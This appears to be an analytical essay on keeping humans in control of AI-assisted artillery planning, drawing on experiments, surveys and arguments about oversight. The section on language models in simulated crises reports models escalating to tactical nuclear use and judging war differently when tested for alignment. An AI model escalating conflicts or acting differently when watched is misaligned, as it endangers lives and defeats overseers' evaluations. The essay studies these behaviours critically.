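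Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people should deliberate before they receive an AI's recommendation. This has limits, since their participants gave an answer first and most still abandoned it when the robot disagreed. Writing down reasons might help more than giving only an answer. The staff at Fort Polk was good at finding errors in the software's draft orders because it had worked out the plan itself. However, officers who have used planning software for years may lose some of that independence. In one experiment in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors when they no longer had its help.

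The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in training. The civilians made almost no distinction. Trained people seem to pay attention to statements about reliability, but in this experiment those statements did not indicate whether the advice was right. A developer who exaggerates a system's testing could therefore mislead careful officers more than careless ones. Longer explanations are not a safe substitute, because earlier studies that Ghosh and colleagues review found that explanations can increase people's confidence in wrong advice. An approver can check a short statement such as "last seen nine hours ago, by one drone."

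An army could cap the number of targets an officer may approve in an hour, but the evidence that this would help is indirect. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people followed the AI slightly more often in the harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points, but those rounds both gave them less time and hid more of the aircraft. People in the drone experiment could study the returning picture for as long as they liked, but they still made mistakes because the picture held no more information. A slower pace helps only if the approver can use the time, for example to request a new image or call the scouts. It also lets some enemy guns escape, so a cap makes more sense for buildings than for launchers that are about to move.

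The comparison between cadets and civilians is encouraging for training, but the nine-country results suggest that a short introduction to AI could do harm, since people with a middling background in it switched most often. Both findings come from comparing different people, and nobody in these studies was tested before and after a course. Training would also have to address the cadets' more common error, rejecting good advice. Practice on cases where the software is right and the officer's first guess is wrong might help.

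An officer who can only accept or refuse a whole fire plan may have to choose between a flawed plan and none. If he can move a strike, change the ammunition or delete a target, he can keep the rest. Lawyers have good reasons to ask for editable plans, but no experiment on fire plans seems to have measured whether editing helps approvers catch more errors. Editing can also introduce errors. If a commander takes two guns off the smoke screen that hides the boats and uses them to cover the trenches, the software has to recompute the plan and show her that the boats will be exposed for longer.

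Before the software proposes a plan, the commander can write down limits, such as no fire on the town, only guided rounds near the clinic, and half the ammunition left at noon. She sets these limits before she sees the software's suggestions, so the suggestions cannot influence them. The software can then check every target and every later change against the limits. This should prevent more foreseeable errors than a 22-second look at each target, though again there is no controlled comparison. The limits do not protect against dangers the commander did not think of or against false data, such as the database entry for the school at Minab.

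Armies could find out what their approvers catch by planting errors in exercise plans, as Ghosh and colleagues did with writing tasks. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that current tests of language models reveal little about how people use them under time pressure and in a hierarchy, where a captain may hesitate to question a plan that the colonel likes. An exercise can include both conditions. Suppose a headquarters hid 20 errors in its plans over a month, and its officers found 16 when they had five minutes per target but only 6 when they had 20 seconds. The commander would then know how many more errors her officers missed when she shortened the meeting, and she could decide how many targets to give an officer before his approval stopped being worth the delay.

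## Whether people would want control even over a better planner

Suppose an army ran such exercises for a year and found that its officers caught few errors and spoiled as many plans as they saved. Some supporters of human control would then stop supporting it, because they want people in charge only while people do the job better. Others would still want people in charge, because they think people should make some decisions no matter how skilful the machine is.

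In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023), Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka call an objection to autonomous weapons *contingent* if it rests on the limits of current technology, and *non-contingent* if it would remain however much the technology improved. The contingent case for keeping people in charge of fire plans would weaken if machine plans beat human plans in a fair blind trial, if software could reliably detect when an approval had expired, or if officers' changes made the machine's plans worse on average.

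None of this would show that a machine should decide what a battle is for, because that is a question of authority. An adviser who understands politics better than most voters still has no right to cast their votes. Surveys can show roughly how many people object to machine control however well the machine plans, and what they would give up to keep people in charge, although no experiment can establish whether that objection is right.

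### Public opinion

In June 2022, Rosendorf and colleagues asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-mandated operation against insurgents in Nigeria. A commander who has learned of a suspected training camp in a village can send either a drone whose remote pilot chooses the target or one whose computer program chooses it without further human input. Different groups received different information about how often each drone mistakes civilians for insurgents. The first share below is the published one, and the others are estimates from the study's reported odds ratios.

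| What participants learned about the risk to civilians | Share who preferred the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Both drones carry the same risk | About 13% |
| The piloted drone is somewhat riskier | About 60% |
| The piloted drone is much riskier | About 65% |

Most of the opposition therefore depended on people's assumption that the machine would make more mistakes. A separate group of 300 Americans, who were given no figures, guessed on average that the autonomous drone would misidentify its target about 55 per cent of the time and the piloted one about 37 per cent.

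About a third of participants still preferred the pilot when he was much more likely than the machine to hit civilians, and widening the machine's advantage barely changed their minds. That third is a rough upper estimate of how many people in the sample would object to the machine however well it performed, since some may not have believed the figures. Few seem to have had the dignity argument in mind. In another survey, of 1,037 Americans, 71 per cent saw no difference in dignity between the two drones, although 41 per cent thought it less ethical for a program to do the killing.

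Information about risk also affects opinion outside the United States. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, and the information shifted opinion in much the same way in all four. Support for autonomous weapons was higher in China than in the other three countries. It made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

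Some opposition to AI weapons depends on what rivals do. In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults about developing AI-enabled weapons, and 48 per cent were opposed while 39 per cent were in favour. Support rose to 53 per cent if people believed another country was working on them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). The question was about AI-enabled weapons in general, so we can infer little from it about who people think should decide to fire.

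In the broadest recent survey, *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), the polling company Ipsos asked 9,000 people in nine countries to rate six military uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". In every country the lowest rating went to a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention", though its average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain, where it was 3.89. People were more willing to accept AI that assists humans by identifying targets for future air strikes or suggesting attack options during combat, which is close to what planning software does now.

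Jungherr and colleagues also measured principled opposition, for example by asking whether machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Once they accounted for other attitudes, this opposition hardly predicted people's views of the six uses taken together. It did predict opposition to the system that kills without human intervention, although general belief in the benefits of AI predicted ratings of that system about four times as strongly. Principled opposition thus seems real but narrow, and it applies much less to software that drafts a plan for a person to approve.

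Jungherr and colleagues called the autonomous system in their question defensive, but "enemy units" normally include soldiers, so the answers do not show what people think of a gun that fires at shells. The researchers expect an offensive system would have met more principled opposition, but they did not ask about one.

### What officers accept

Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the U.S. Army War College, surveyed officers there and at the Naval War College in October 2023. Many future generals and admirals come from this group, but the survey used a convenience sample, which does not represent the armed forces as a whole.

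In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) gave each officer one of five descriptions of a military technology. Four combined tactical or strategic decisions with oversight by people or by machines, and the fifth specified neither. The officers rated their trust and support from 1 to 5. Compared with the unspecified version, trust was 18.8 per cent lower when machines oversaw strategic decisions and 10.5 per cent lower when people did. Of the four combinations, officers most supported machine oversight of tactical decisions, though they supported it more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests that they may feel obliged to accept a kind of warfare they would not have chosen.

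A C-RAM engagement and a brigade's fire plan are both tactical, so this study gives no reason to think that officers treat them differently. If anything, the officers most wanted to keep human control over the decisions closest to policy.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) comes closer to comparing defence with attack. Each officer rated nine imaginary technologies for a large war against an equally strong enemy. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including the purpose, the degree of autonomy, the precision and the number of civilian deaths. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.66 for technology used for protection and significantly lower for strike technology. Full autonomy reduced trust in strike systems further.

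Because the features varied independently, the results also help to separate the two reasons for wanting control. Average trust was 0.68 when people and machines shared control and 0.59 under full autonomy. The autonomous versions were on average just as precise and killed no more civilians, so stated performance cannot explain the gap. Part of it may be a matter of principle, as for the officer who wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Part may be a suspicion that an autonomous machine would do worse in battle than its stated figures.

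Performance still mattered more than autonomy. Trust was 0.31 lower for systems with the most civilian deaths than for those with the fewest, over three times the effect of full autonomy. The officers also trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control.

Lushenko defined trust as an expectation that the technology will perform reliably, which captures worries about performance better than objections on principle. He also presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, although the scenario mentioned only a new army technology in a large war. No published survey of officers seems to have directly compared automating the interception of shells with automating the planning of fires.

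### Holding fire for political reasons

The best argument for human control of fire plans that would still hold if machines planned better is that governments fight for political aims, and only they have the authority to decide what those aims are worth. A fire plan can serve the brigade well and still damage those aims by widening the war.

Suppose at 04:30 the government learns that officers from a neighbouring country are in the farmhouse that houses the enemy's command post. Killing them could bring that country into the war. The strike might still be lawful and help the crossing, but the government would want to hold fire. It might also want to spare the enemy's tanks to signal limited aims, or it might agree to a ceasefire at dawn and need the guns silent within minutes.

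A capable machine planner could allow for all this if somebody told it. But governments change their minds, sometimes late, and they may not tell their own brigades about secret talks. The machine would also have no authority to give up the ridge for a better chance of peace, however well it planned.

This argument supports people being able to set and change the aims and to stop the guns. It does not require a person to write the plan or approve every target. A stop order is useful only if it arrives in time, and Paul Scharre, an American writer on autonomous weapons, doubts that it would if machines set the pace. "How do you end a war that's happening at superhuman speeds?" he asked Luisa Rodriguez in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He says some Chinese scholars call the point at which war outpaces human control a "battlefield singularity". An army can keep a fire plan from reaching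 that point by building in pauses at which the guns wait for confirmation.

Governments have insisted on political control most firmly over nuclear weapons. After the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy and other leaders adopted guidelines that gave senior officials as well as soldiers a role in any decision to launch, according to The Nation's *Alexa, Send Nukes*. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will remain in control of nuclear use, according to Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026).

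A government can sometimes gain by giving up control. An article in War on the Rocks argues that automation could make a nuclear threat more believable. An enemy may doubt that a leader would carry out a suicidal threat but has less reason to doubt a machine that nobody can call off. Being unable to call it off is also dangerous if the enemy misjudges the machine or the government changes its mind. In the river crossing, this kind of automation would remove the option of sparing the farmhouse.

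Shooting down a shell takes away hardly any of a government's political options. It may preserve some, because a government is under less pressure to retaliate when its soldiers have survived an attack.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have had language models play the leaders of countries to test whether the models would widen a war. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Schneider and colleagues (2024) tested five models that are now long out of date. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

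Later work suggests that people can influence this behaviour. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes two simple interventions that reduced escalation by a small model without safety training. The game lasted 14 simulated days and let each country choose from a fixed list of 27 actions. It did not score whether a country achieved its aims, so a player could have looked restrained by giving in.

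The most detailed experiment is in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 nuclear crises against one another and against copies of themselves. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and occasionally an "accident" replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one.

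*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports that the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. They sometimes reduced the violence, but Payne found that no model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. Deadlines changed the models' behaviour sharply. GPT-5.2 became much more willing to escalate when there was a deadline. Against the other models, it won three-quarters of the games with a deadline and lost every game without one.

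League and Dawson ran their own game, in which two nuclear-armed countries dispute a border. When the models set their own goals, they avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. This suggests that the instructions may matter more than any built-in aggression. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and unlike Payne's game, theirs let players write their own moves, so they could not say what caused the different results.

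There are good reasons not to treat these games as forecasts:

- **The questions affect the answers.** *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research on how the formatting of a prompt changes a model's answers and on the unreliability of models at multiple-choice questions. Many of the games use a menu of actions.
- **Models may behave differently under test.** They judge war differently when somebody is testing their alignment, as the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) puts it.
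- **The game itself may escalate.** Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that when a language model also decides the results of the players' moves, it can push the story towards war whatever the players intended. He wants nobody to use such games for planning without an auditable argument that they are safe, though he thinks they are useful for exposing failures.
- **People might escalate too.** Payne says that simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning. He cites one earlier comparison, in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

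None of the models planned artillery fires, and newer ones may behave differently. The results are still relevant because escalation rose with an explicit objective in one experiment and with a deadline in another, and a fire plan normally has both, as in an order to take the ridge by noon. A commander who gave software those instructions would also need to tell it what the government wants to avoid. Better models might remove the danger of escalation, but the government would still have reason to keep its power to stop the guns.

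### What control might cost

The most serious objection to all of this, which critics also raise against the responsibility argument, is that insisting on human control may lead to avoidable deaths. Lushenko cites Hammes and Riesen, who argue that the military has a duty to use AI to minimise civilian casualties.

How many more people die under human control depends on the form that control takes. Suppose that in 100 operations, plans by human staffs lead to 1,000 deaths among civilians and friendly soldiers, while a machine's plans lead to 700. Human planning then leads to 300 more deaths. But the army could instead have officers approve the machine's plans. If the officers stop strikes that would have killed 60 people, but their delays and mistaken refusals lead to 100 other deaths, the total is 740, which is 40 more than with the machine alone.

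Anyone who argues for removing the person therefore has to show that the machine alone does better than the machine with a competent approver who has time to check, not just better than a staff working without it.

The comparison must also include rare disasters. Suppose that removing the approver adds a 1 in 100,000 chance per operation of widening the war, and that a wider war would kill 100,000 people. That adds an average of 100 deaths per 100 operations, more than the 40 lives saved. To be 95 per cent confident that the added risk is below 1 in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 operations without such a disaster, more than any army can observe. The advocate can fairly answer that people also start wider wars, out of anger or by mistake, and that nobody has measured how often approvers prevent them.

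Fewer deaths per operation might also tempt governments to launch more operations. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) notes that research suggests uncrewed weapons might affect leaders' willingness to use lethal force, but the effect is still unclear.

If an advocate could show all this, supporters of a right to control that does not depend on who plans better would have to say how many deaths they would accept to keep it. The dead would include soldiers in the boats and civilians in the town, and many of those civilians would have no vote in the government that claimed the right. Keeping the power to set aims and stop the guns would probably cause few extra deaths, because a government can hold that power without delaying most strikes. Requiring an officer to choose every target would be much harder to justify if his choices killed more civilians than the machine's.
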